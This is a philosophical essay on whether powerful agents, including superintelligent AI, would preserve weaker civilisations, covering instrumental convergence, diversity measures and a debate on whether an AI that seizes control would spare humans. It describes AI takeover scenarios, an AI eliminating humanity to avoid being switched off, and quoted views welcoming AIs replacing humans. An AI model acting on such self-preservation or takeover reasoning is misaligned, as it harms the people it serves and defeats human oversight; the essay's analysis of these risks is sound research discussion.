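# Would advanced agents protect other minds and civilisations when threatened?

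## What it means to preserve others, and what counts as a threat

The question is whether an agent strong enough to wipe out the others it deals with would preserve them and their ways of life, and which dangers would lead it to stop. The agent might be an old technological civilisation from beyond Earth (none has been observed), a superintelligent AI or a future humanity. Ethics, game theory, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and AI research all touch on this question.

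An agent that wants to preserve civilisations could still have a reason to destroy one. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) describe such a case in *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* A long-established civilisation, which values civilisations for their own sake and wants many different ones to last, watches the Earth from afar. From the changing gases in Earth's atmosphere, it infers that a young society is expanding fast and damaging its planet. Humans cannot yet hurt anyone beyond that planet, but a rapidly expanding civilisation might one day destroy others, and it becomes harder to stop as it spreads. If the watchers doubt that humanity will change course, they have a reason to destroy it early to protect the others. Baum and colleagues do not claim that this is likely, and they say that the odds are hard to estimate.

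### Who protects, and what

The watchers are an *advanced agent*, meaning an agent, or a society coordinated enough to act as one, that can destroy or preserve the others it deals with. A superintelligence, which the philosopher Bostrom defines in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, could be another. He thinks the first one might well have no rival, in which case it could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference. An agent with those options could therefore keep itself safe without killing.

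An advanced agent might protect a *value-bearing system*, meaning anything whose existence or condition matters morally on some serious view, such as a mind, a culture, a species, an ecosystem or a civilisation. The term is broad because these views cover a wide range of things. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys theories on which natural and artificial things other than humans are valuable for their own sake. An advanced agent might hold any or none of these theories.

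*Diversity* means how different the members of a set are from one another, not how many there are. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from a definition with three parts: the number of categories in a group, how evenly the members are spread across them, and how different the categories are from one another. A rodent and a frog make a more diverse pair than a rodent and a marsupial, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals. Diversity is a property of groups, so a single frog has none. People disagree about how to measure diversity and how much it is worth.

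An agent that protects others may therefore be protecting particular existing beings, the number of beings, or the differences among them, and protecting one of these doesn't always protect the others. Baum and Owe discuss a thought experiment by Levy in which an "assimilation machine" painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. Everyone survives, but the minority culture is lost. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent which wanted as many civilisations as possible, or as wide a range of them as possible, might destroy one to use its resources for others. They think this possibility is highly remote in humanity's case, but it shows that an agent concerned with numbers or variety wouldn't necessarily protect any particular being or civilisation.

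### From leaving alone to destroying

An advanced agent could leave a weaker civilisation alone, destroy it, or do something in between, such as restricting it, confining it, or keeping only a record or copy of it.

The mildest treatment is to watch from out of sight, perhaps from among the asteroids, which writers on extraterrestrial life call the zoo hypothesis. Restriction appears in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which suggests that old civilisations may be lying dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. Such a civilisation has to decide what to do about young ones that arise inside its territory. It could prevent them from arising, though our existence counts against that. Otherwise it must limit their technology or eventually bring them into its own system.

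Confinement goes further. Baum and colleagues mention extraterrestrials who keep humans as pets or for entertainment, much as humans keep performing sea lions. They also mention an artificial planetarium around the Earth that would show its inhabitants an empty universe. They list this as a way for extraterrestrials to hide, but it would also confine what humans can know, and humans wouldn't notice. The next step after confinement is to keep only museum specimens, archives or digital copies, and the last is to keep nothing.

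Few people would disagree about the two ends of this range. The cases in between are harder, because whether a civilisation has been preserved depends on what one thinks was worth preserving. If a population is healthy but barred from advancing its technology past a set limit, someone who cares about individual lives may count it as preserved, while someone who cares about a civilisation's power to direct its own future may say that the civilisation ended when the limit was imposed.

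The sharpest disagreement is over whether copying a person preserves them. Bostrom describes uploading, the scanning of a brain and the running of its structure on a computer, as a process that keeps memory and personality. The upload is a survivor if a person is a pattern of memory and character, but only a close likeness of someone who has died if a person is a living body with a continuous history. The agent's own nature might affect which view it takes. Bostrom's later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) observes that software agents able to duplicate themselves need not care much about any particular body or copy, and that continuity of goals might be a key part of survival for them. Such an agent could store a copy of humanity, destroy the original, and sincerely believe that it had lost nothing important.

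### Where the danger comes from

An outside rival is the most familiar kind of threat. Sandberg and colleagues expect that if a mature civilisation meets others, they will be roughly equal to it in ability and it will meet them at the edges of its territory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that peace between two such parties can be stable while each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction, but not once one side finds a sure way to win. A weaker civilisation with no part in the conflict may still suffer from it, for instance if its protector needs resources for defence.

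The danger may also come from the protected system itself, as in the case of the watchers and the Earth. A system that is weak now can still be a threat, because it may grow stronger. Bengio and colleagues describe a version in which the danger comes much sooner. An AI with a strong goal of self-preservation has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and in the extreme case, eliminating humanity would permanently remove that possibility.

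Threats can also come from members of the agent's own society, including its offshoots and successors. Sandberg and colleagues note that a subgroup in a young technological civilisation might destroy the whole of it, by accident or on purpose, which gives civilisations a reason to build strong central coordination. Baum and colleagues write that extraterrestrials may be as divided as humans are. One faction might want to protect a weaker neighbour while another wants to exploit it, so the neighbour's fate could depend on which faction is in power.

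Agents can compete for resources without hostility. Bengio and colleagues compare advanced AI to an invasive species, which crowds out native species because it is better at living in their habitat. They think the comparison fits because developers design AI systems to do what humans do. Humans have also driven many species to extinction without intending to. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom writes that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

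The remedy depends on the source of the danger. An agent can deter a rival, and it can watch or restrain a dangerous ward. Neither approach protects a harmless population living on matter and energy the agent wants. That population's survival depends on whether the agent is willing to forgo those resources.

### What powerful agents would want

Something has *final* value to an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if the agent values it for what it brings about. A varied set of tools, for example, has instrumental value because it helps with complicated jobs. Final value need not come from an object's own properties. Baum and Owe repeat the example of Napoleon's hat, which people value for its own sake even though only its link to Napoleon sets it apart from other hats. The distinction matters greatly for a weaker civilisation, because an agent that values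 it only instrumentally will do so only while it needs what the civilisation provides.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* implies that a highly intelligent agent need not care about others for their own sake. He argues that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that may be unable to hold complicated goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis can be true even if there are moral facts that a fully rational being would act on. Because the thesis is about what is possible and not how likely it is, we can't infer from it that advanced agents will be indifferent to others, only that their intelligence doesn't guarantee they will be kind.

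Bostrom's second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it survives, so most goals give it a reason to survive. Most also give it reasons to keep the goal unchanged, think better, improve its technology and acquire resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as one that cared only about its home planet, could use distant matter to build defences for the planet or to compute better ways of running it, and self-copying probes would let it gather that matter with little effort.

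Thorstad (2026) disputes how much this predicts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own ends, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Fears that AI will disempower humanity depend on the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he finds no good argument for that.

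Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with a formal model. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and finds that on several definitions of power the agent is more likely than not to pursue it. But he also proves that such definitions cannot rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis gives no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

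Advanced agents are close to that end of the range almost by definition, so Tarsney's result makes it reasonable to expect them to have some interest in security and resources. It does not address Thorstad's point about the bank. An agent that also values others for their own sake has a reason to leave them what it could take, and we can't infer from instrumental convergence whether an agent has that reason.

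The extreme case of power is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one, but a world government would not qualify if an alien civilisation were within reach. A singleton has no outside rival to fear, though it still has to keep its own members in check and decide how to use resources. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to guard against stagnation and error.

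### A rough way to weigh it

The comparison below is a simplification made for the present discussion. It comes from no published model, and its job is to keep the arguments in order. An agent preserves another system when

V + I ≥ C + pL

V is the final value the agent places on the other system, and I is the system's usefulness to the agent. C is the burden of upkeep, including any land, energy or matter the agent goes without. The chance that the system does harm is p, and L is the loss if it does. That loss may fall on third parties, as in the case of the watchers, who fear for other civilisations. The alternative to preserving the system is assumed to be destruction that uses no resources and always works. This makes destruction look better than it is, since real attacks can fail or provoke revenge.

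Suppose that an agent has a young neighbour and sets V at 40, I at 10, C at 5 and L at 1,000, in its own units. If p is 3 per cent, the left side comes to 50 and the right side to 35, so the neighbour survives. If p is 6 per cent, the right side rises to 65 and the neighbour does not survive. The two sides are equal when p is 4.5 per cent. If L is instead 100,000, because the agent fears for its whole future, they are equal when p is 0.045 per cent, or about one chance in 2,200. Where the possible loss is very large, the decision depends on tiny probabilities, which are the hardest for an agent to estimate.

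Destruction is seldom the only alternative to freedom, however. With L back at 1,000 and p at 6 per cent for a free neighbour, the options might look like this:

| Treatment | V | I | C | pL | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left free | 40 | 10 | 5 | 60 | −15 |
| Confined | 30 | 4 | 20 | 10 | +4 |
| Kept only as a copy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confinement scores slightly higher. But an agent that considered a copy as good as the original would set the copy's V at 40 instead of 2, which would raise the balance for copying to +40, so the definition of "preserved" can determine who lives.

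This sum resembles a ranking from conservation economics, which Weitzman (1998) derived in *The Noah's Ark Problem* for choosing what to conserve on a limited budget. Here, C represents limited means, and the term pL adds danger. The sum works well for a dangerous ward and for competition for resources, which is counted in C even when p is zero. It works less well for an equal rival, because the chance that a rival attacks depends partly on what it expects the agent to do, so p is no longer a fixed number.

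Some agents believe that certain beings may not be traded off for any gain. They would rule out destroying those beings before applying the formula, though they might still use it to choose between leaving them free and restricting them. Others, such as Thorstad, hold a softer version of this view. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he will not abandon them even for great gain.

An agent could also limit its own future choices. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and to let others verify this, so that they can safely deal with it. If it had promised a neighbour safety, it would not redo the calculation each time p rose.

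## Which values would lead an agent to protect diversity

The final value an agent places on another civilisation, V in the sum above, depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that likes variety may still not protect every civilisation, because replacing some members of a collection can sometimes make it more varied.

### Whether diversity is good in itself

Most governments have endorsed the idea that the variety of life matters for its own sake. The preamble to the UN's convention on biodiversity refers to the intrinsic value of biological diversity, and Baum and Owe note that every UN member state except the United States has ratified the convention. They use "intrinsic value" to mean value that a thing would have even if it had no relation to anything else.

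Philosophers have found this harder to defend than the treaty suggests. Sober observes that environmentalists who cared only about diversity would hardly be troubled by losing a few species from a world with very many, yet some worry a great deal about any extinction. Levy designed his assimilation machine to make the same point about cultures. Baum and Owe agree that people who mourn a single species or culture must value something besides diversity, but reply that these people may value diversity as well.

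Other critics describe cases where more diversity looks bad. Bouville points out that prisons hold far fewer women than men, so courts could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women. He and Sarkar add that a healthy, wealthy population becomes more diverse when some of its members fall ill or become poor. Baum and Owe answer that illness and poverty are differences in how much people have of a single good thing, such as health or wealth, whereas people who value biodiversity care about different types of living things.

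Baum and Owe use a thought experiment to test whether diversity has value when it is useful to nobody. The universe is about to end, and only a capsule holding three objects will survive. Each object can be a blargh, a criftula or a dombit, and nothing is known about these except that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe would send one of each, and they would still hope for that outcome if the objects were chosen by chance. Since nobody will ever see or use the contents, they conclude that the variety itself is good.

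Their intuition weakens when the capsule's contents are bad. They tentatively think that if it had to hold three people in excruciating pain, it would be better for all three to suffer the same kind than three different kinds. This matters for *moral diversity*, the diversity of values among those who hold power. Baum and Owe note that someone confident in their own moral views will see other views as inferior and the people who hold them as pursuing worse ends. An advanced agent could therefore enjoy a variety of languages and bodies but still regard values that differ from its own as mistaken.

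They also ask how much diversity is worth when it competes with other goods. Suppose a genie offers to rearrange all the matter in the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible might ask for the one arrangement of atoms that produces the most wellbeing, repeated everywhere. One of the two authors would give up none of that wellbeing for a less repetitive universe, and would use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up a little. Both think diversity should count for little against other intrinsic values, though they are less sure of this than they are that diversity has some value. These are two people's intuitions, and an alien might not share them, but even on this sympathetic account, valuing diversity gives a civilisation only weak protection.

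### How to measure it

An agent that set out to maximise diversity would need a way to measure it. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to build one from the distances between pairs. Let d(i, R) be the distance from a member i to its closest relative in a group R. A group with one member has a diversity of zero. For a larger group S,

D(S) = the largest value, over every member i, of D(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

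A group's diversity equals the diversity of what remains after removing one member, plus the distance from that member to its nearest relative among the rest. If the total depends on which member comes out, the group's diversity is the highest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rodent and a marsupial are a distance of 2 apart and each is 6 from a frog. The rodent and the marsupial together have a diversity of 2, and either of them with the frog has a diversity of 6. To calculate the diversity of all three, we can first remove the rodent, which leaves a pair with a diversity of 6, and then add the rodent's distance of 2 from the marsupial, for a total of 8. Removing the marsupial or the frog first also gives 8.

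If there is room for only two, a diversity maximiser saves the frog and one of the mammals. Many people would save both mammals, perhaps because they think mammals have richer minds or because they like them more. In *What to Preserve* (1993), Weitzman separates such reasons from diversity but allows a decision-maker to count both. The last column below does this by adding a direct value of 10 for each mammal and 3 for the frog.

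| Saved | Diversity | Diversity plus direct value |
|---|---|---|
| Rodent and marsupial | 2 | 22 |
| Rodent and frog | 6 | 19 |
| Marsupial and frog | 6 | 19 |
| All three | 8 | 31 |

Weitzman applied his measure to the world's fifteen species of crane, using distances based on their DNA. After consulting crane specialists, he put the chance of extinction in the wild within fifty years at 35 per cent for both the whooping crane and the Siberian crane. Saving the whooping crane is a celebrated cause, and its one wild flock had grown from 16 birds in 1941 to about 150. But the whooping crane has a close relative, the Eurasian crane, at a distance of 29, while the Siberian crane's nearest relative is at a distance of 107. If every other species survives, losing the Siberian crane would reduce diversity more than three times as much as losing the whooping crane.

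The same data show how much a species' importance depends on which others survive. The black crowned and grey crowned cranes of Africa are 86 apart, and both are well over 300 from every other crane. Losing the grey crowned crane reduces diversity by about 86 if the black crowned crane survives, but by about 348 if the black one is already gone. Similarly, a civilisation under the care of a diversity maximiser would become less valuable to the agent if it found or made another like it.

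### Replacing a civilisation with something better

Suppose an advanced agent has many worlds, one of which is home to ten billion people who threaten nobody. The agent could painlessly clear that world and settle one of two new populations there. These figures are also invented.

| Option | Total welfare | Distance from nearest other civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing people | 80 | 3 |
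| Settle a happier people, identical to one elsewhere | 100 | 0 |
| Settle strange new minds | 60 | 9 |

An agent that maximises total welfare chooses the happier people. Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it treats persons as mere containers for value, as this agent does when it sacrifices some people for happier ones. A post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) calls the usual form of the complaint senseless, but praises the philosopher G. A. Cohen for restating it as the complaint that a maximiser treats valuable things as fungible, or interchangeable with anything of equal value.

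Some influential people have spoken favourably of AIs replacing humans. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since he thinks it arrogant to believe that our form should last for ever. It also cites a *New York Times* account in which Google's co-founder Larry Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing until the best won, and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting.

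An agent that maximises diversity would replace people with stranger minds, even if the new minds were less happy. It would then replace those minds too if it thought of something stranger. Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes whatever is put into it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. If all of humanity went in, everyone might come out speaking one shared language, so that society could still function, and a second language unrelated to anyone else's. Baum and Owe feel some pull towards a moderate amount of diversity, but on balance they think that more is better when all else is equal. All else is not equal when the new minds are less happy than the people they replace, but an agent that cared only about diversity would ignore that difference.

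An agent that held Cohen's own view would usually save the existing people. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable. He thinks we have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them, and that this sometimes means accepting less value overall.

The bias has limits, but in a preliminary remark quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), Cohen declines to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. If an agent required a replacement to be at least 50% better, it would keep the ten billion people, valued at 80, when the alternative offered 100, but replace them when it offered 130, because the threshold would be 120.

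A distant civilisation might not share this bias. Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount or type of value it contains. A person may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. An AI built by humans would have a special relation to humanity, but extraterrestrials would not. An agent without that relation could still value humanity as the particular thing it is, but nothing in Cohen's account requires it to.

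Later philosophers disagree about where the reason to preserve valuable things comes from, and their answers affect which agents would have reason to protect a civilisation. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces it to the pain of losing things we have become attached to. On this view, an agent with no attachment to humans would only have to consider humans' attachments to their own lives and cultures, and if they all died suddenly and painlessly, there might be nobody left to feel the loss. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an "object-affecting" explanation, in which the reason comes from how destruction affects the valuable object itself. An agent with no attachment to humans could also act on that reason.

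Maximisers have a reply to Cohen too. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that they can explain many of his cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value. A hundred-thousand-year-old civilisation would then count as more valuable than a happier one the agent made yesterday. However, the article also grants that we may have stronger reasons to preserve historically significant things than to create more of them, which simple maximising would not capture.

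An agent might refuse to trade certain beings for any gain because it thinks every person has a claim not to be killed. The happier people and the strange minds do not exist yet, so none of them can complain if the agent never creates them. This agent would keep the existing population even if the replacement offered 1,000.

But this agent protects the people more firmly than it protects their civilisation. If everyone willingly walked into Levy's assimilation machine, it would have no reason to stop them. The agent would also have to recognise the inhabitants as persons, which it might fail to do if their minds were very unlike its own. A forest or a language has no claims of this kind.

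### More resources and more copies

The welfare maximiser in this example has *linear returns* to resources, meaning that another ten billion happy beings are worth as much to it when it has a million worlds as when it has one. An agent has *diminishing returns* if each addition is worth less to it than the one before.

Diminishing returns can reverse the choice between the existing people and the happier ones. Suppose that the happier people already fill nine worlds. With linear returns, a tenth world of them is worth 100, more than the existing people's 80. Suppose instead that the value of each kind of civilisation grows with the square root of the number of worlds it occupies. The tenth world is then worth 100 × (√10 − √9), or about 16, while the existing people, the only ones of their kind, still count for 80. Diminishing returns can also count against existing people. If the ten billion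 people were the tenth world of their kind, they would count for only about 13, and the agent would replace them with the strange minds, which are worth 60.

An agent of this sort can produce variety without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose it has 100 empty star systems, and a system is worth 10 if devoted to one way of life and 8 if devoted to another. With linear returns, the agent devotes all 100 to the first. With square-root returns to each, it maximises 10√a + 8√b, where a + b = 100, by devoting about 61 systems to the first and 39 to the second.

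Diminishing returns to territory as a whole instead make an agent less greedy. If the value of an empire grows with the square root of its size, the first star system adds 1 and the ten-thousandth adds 0.005. Even slight concern for the inhabitants of that last system could outweigh the gain from taking it. Under linear returns, the last system is worth as much as the first, so the agent would have to care much more about the inhabitants to leave them alone.

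The four kinds of agent differ on whether an identical copy adds value. A welfare maximiser values a happy copy as much as a happy original, but a diversity maximiser gives the copy no additional value, because under Weitzman's measure no diversity is lost when one of two identical populations goes extinct. A diversity maximiser with a perfect copy of humanity would therefore see no loss of diversity if the original died. It could still keep both as insurance. If each had an independent 35 per cent chance of dying out, keeping both would raise the chance that at least one survives from 65 per cent to almost 88 per cent.

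Cohen's conservative might care about each copy as the particular thing it is. An agent that respects persons has no duty to make copies, but once a copy is a living person, it has the same claim as anyone else. For Baum and Owe, a second identical cup in their capsule would add something, but less than the first.

### Rules for a benevolent AI

The problem of copies also arises in Özkural's *Godseed* (2014), which looks for goals that would make a very powerful AI benevolent towards any species, not only humans. Özkural proposes several rules, one of which is to maximise the number of free minds. An AI that followed it would protect the weak as well as the strong and let each person think and act freely, so long as they did not threaten anyone else's freedom. But if only the number of minds matters, the AI could fill the universe with identical small ones. Small minds presumably need less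 matter and energy, so larger minds such as ours would be a poor use of resources.

Özkural suggests adding requirements to the rule, such as that the minds differ from one another or meet a minimum standard of conscious thought. But he fears that a huge variety of new cultures could cause chaos and use up resources quickly, and that the resulting competition would favour the most powerful. He therefore proposes something like a constitution that would set out the rights and limits of a "minimally viable civilized mind". Whoever defined "civilised" would then decide which minds the AI had to protect.

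He thinks it would be less risky to give an AI the goal of preserving life and culture and spreading them throughout the universe. Such an AI would try to prevent the eradication of life and allow as much variety as possible. It might carry living things to barren planets, extend the lifespan of inhabited ones and teach science to their inhabitants. If culture means any new information, everything that humans produce would qualify for preservation, but if it means only useful science and technology, the AI would have little reason to keep our songs. If humans threatened the Earth's biosphere, Özkural writes, the AI would intervene and "perhaps decimate humans to heal the earth".

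A third rule, to maximise wisdom, could produce an AI that consumes whole star systems and stores them in digital form. It would preserve much information about civilisations but few of the civilisations themselves. Özkural concludes that no single rule seems sufficient, and he prefers to combine several goals and add constraints, such as a general rule against interfering with other intelligent agents. That seems right, because an agent that pursued any one of these goals without limit would treat everything the goal leaves out as raw material. But adding goals helps only if the agent gives real weight to each of them, and the constraint against interference protects a particular civilisation more than any maximising goal does.

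### Would most advanced agents want variety?

The agents discussed so far value things humans can recognise, such as happiness, variety or freedom. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks most possible agents would not value such things. His essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed version of human values shapes it. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings utterly unlike us, with goals he could not understand, but he doesn't expect one to come about by default.

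Yudkowsky bases his argument on boredom. Any agent with a goal has a reason to try different methods, because it may find a better one. But once it has explored enough, it usually does best to repeat the best method it has found. Humans are unusual in wanting some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to the particular way our minds evolved. He suggests that a mind with every human value except this one might replay a single ideal experience until the end of time. He thinks that human value has several such components, and that losing just one could make the future worthless.

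Variety alone would not satisfy him either. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, tells a story about an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but no conscious being is there to watch them. An agent that maximised diversity might rate this universe highly. One of Soares's characters also points out that humans would look just as single-minded to an agent that wanted titanium cubes, since we would keep filling galaxies with happy people and never set one aside for cubes.

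The weakest part of the argument is the word "most", which suggests that an advanced agent's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. No actual agent gets its goals that way. Özkural objects that we know only our own minds and those of other animals, and that nobody has explored the space of possible minds well enough to say what a typical one is like. Natural selection might repeatedly produce creatures that feel pleasure and pain, and perhaps creatures that tire of repetition, since an animal that never tried anything new could easily get stuck with a poor source of food. A civilisation that lasted long enough to reach the stars would also have a long cultural history in which its members had to find ways to live with people who disagreed with them. An AI that learns from human writing starts from a record of human values, even if it doesn't adopt them.

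This reply makes a future without variety less certain, but it doesn't show that such a future is unlikely. Evolution also favours organisms that copy themselves and take resources from others. Training can give an AI goals that resemble human ones but lack the parts that matter most. In Soares's story, for example, the puppets are roughly human in shape because of drives the AI picked up in training. If Yudkowsky is right that one missing component can ruin everything, a close resemblance is not enough. He asserts this more than he proves it, and says that a full defence would take far more than one essay.

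An agent that shared our dislike of repetition might still see no reason to leave another civilisation alone, because it could satisfy its curiosity with mathematics or with simulated worlds of its own design. A taste for novelty would give that civilisation some protection if the agent thought independent minds could surprise it in ways its own inventions could not.

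## How little concern would be enough

An advanced agent with only a weak concern for humans might still spare them if doing so cost it almost nothing. People often apply this thought to superintelligent AI and find it reassuring. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. An AI that took control would have vast amounts of matter and energy, and keeping humans alive would use a tiny share of them.
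2. It would probably care about humans at least slightly.
3. An AI that cared slightly would be willing to give up that tiny share.
4. It would care in a way that kept humans alive, and would not turn them into something it liked better.
5. Nothing else, such as a danger from humans, would make sparing them much more expensive.

If all five are true, humans would probably survive. Short versions of the argument usually mention only the low cost and the slight concern.

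### What survival would cost

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them, even though they own very little that it needs. It could burn the Earth's living things for fuel as well as collect the Sun's energy, so it would have no reason to choose between them. If it enclosed the Sun to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that a ruined climate is a more plausible cause of death, because very rapid industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

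In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates how much of the Sun's light would escape through a gap left for Earth in that enclosure. Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault would not send you $77 just because he is rich.

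Critics pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions to charity. One of them added that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky says he meant the comparison only as an answer to people who think the size of the solar system will protect us from an AI that doesn't care about us. His point is that a large fortune makes no difference to you unless its owner wants to spend some of it on you. If an AI did want humans to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

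For an AI that planned to settle other galaxies, the main disadvantage of sparing humans would be delay, because the universe is expanding and galaxies that the AI could reach today will later be out of reach. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by something more like a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. If the reachable resources shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of them, which is within that range.

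Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take even less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth would scan people's brains and use the planet for something else. Greenblatt counts being uploaded in this way as death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

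Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that we spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods most of us don't believe in.

### Would a superintelligent AI care at all?

Soares accepts that an AI that cared about humans in the right way would let them live. But he thinks intelligence does not automatically produce concern for others. He also thinks that giving an AI even a tiny amount of this concern, in a form that lasts as the AI becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend.

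In another exchange with Soares, Christiano explained why he expects a little concern anyway. He argued that people care slightly about whether actual cows get what those cows want, besides liking to have cows around. He called this kindness, but Soares thought the word had too many other associations and suggested *pseudokindness*, which here means a disposition to give some weight to what existing weaker agents want, whatever its psychological basis. An AI could be pseudokind without feeling any warmth. A person who gives a cow a life he thinks is better than the one it would choose could be kind in the ordinary sense without being pseudokind.

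Christiano thinks that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker agents want. Since humans are our only example of a highly intelligent mind, he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which is a million times less. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy and have many parts, any of which might include some concern for what weaker agents want. Such a small concern would use so few of the AI's resources that there would be hardly any pressure to remove it.

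Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarises him, traces human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, usually lived among allies, and used empathy to predict one another. An AI would have a different history. Christiano replies that if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce. An AI's training has its own accidents, since it learns to imitate people who are often kind, and its trainers reward it for seeming kind.

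He did find one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution made humans kind when they were not clever enough to see every case where kindness didn't benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were often a serious disadvantage in training, the AI would eventually lose it.

Christiano says he could understand someone putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put it at 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because he hoped the AI would want to trade with aliens. He gave only about 1 per cent to the AI having picked up such concern in training. He reasoned that developers who managed to make an AI care about humans for their own sake would probably also have prevented it from taking over.

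This is a good reason to lower Christiano's odds, because the AIs that seize power will not be a random sample of all AIs. However, it doesn't justify near-certainty that they would care nothing for us. Developers might give an AI a little concern for humans, but not enough to stop it from taking control, just as a conqueror may feel some pity for the people he conquers.

### Why slight caring may buy nothing

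An AI that would prefer humans to exist, other things being equal, might still decline to give up resources to preserve them. Another of Greenblatt's readers objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. An AI that values each additional galaxy as much as the last will weigh humanity against a whole galaxy every time it decides whether to preserve it.

Suppose that the AI can settle a billion galaxies, that it must give up one of them to spare humanity, and that it values humanity a tenth as much as its first galaxy. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it takes the extra galaxy and humanity dies. If the value it gets from galaxies instead grows with the square root of their number, the billionth galaxy adds only about 0.000016 times as much value as the first, so the AI values humanity more than 6,000 times as much as that last galaxy.

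Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means something stronger than a faint preference, namely being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that is in absolute terms. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter might not be willing to do this, but pointed out that people often are. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

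His definition answers the objection, but it also makes slight caring less likely, because a faint preference for human survival no longer counts. The evidence that AIs absorb some human attitudes from training supports a faint preference more strongly than a willingness to give up a galaxy.

### Caring in the wrong way

Soares also doubts that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures who understood friendship. He guesses that if humans met a young alien species, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than grant its wishes or leave it alone. An AI that treated us this way might change our preferences to the ones it wants us to have.

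*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, compares an AI that cares a little about humans to a conservationist who wants to protect nature but would gladly edit out mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that liked humans might edit humans too. It might also give people exactly what they ask for until someone asks it to destroy everyone, or hold them permanently to the moral views of the 2020s. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The site offers these as illustrations, not predictions.

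Christiano replied that ordinary helpers pay attention to whether their help is welcome. If we tried to help some creatures and they hated what we proposed, most of us would try something else. We can notice that a species doesn't want to be killed without working out everything it would want if it were wiser. Soares answered that creatures with inconsistent wishes might agree to every step along a path and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange shifted his view slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

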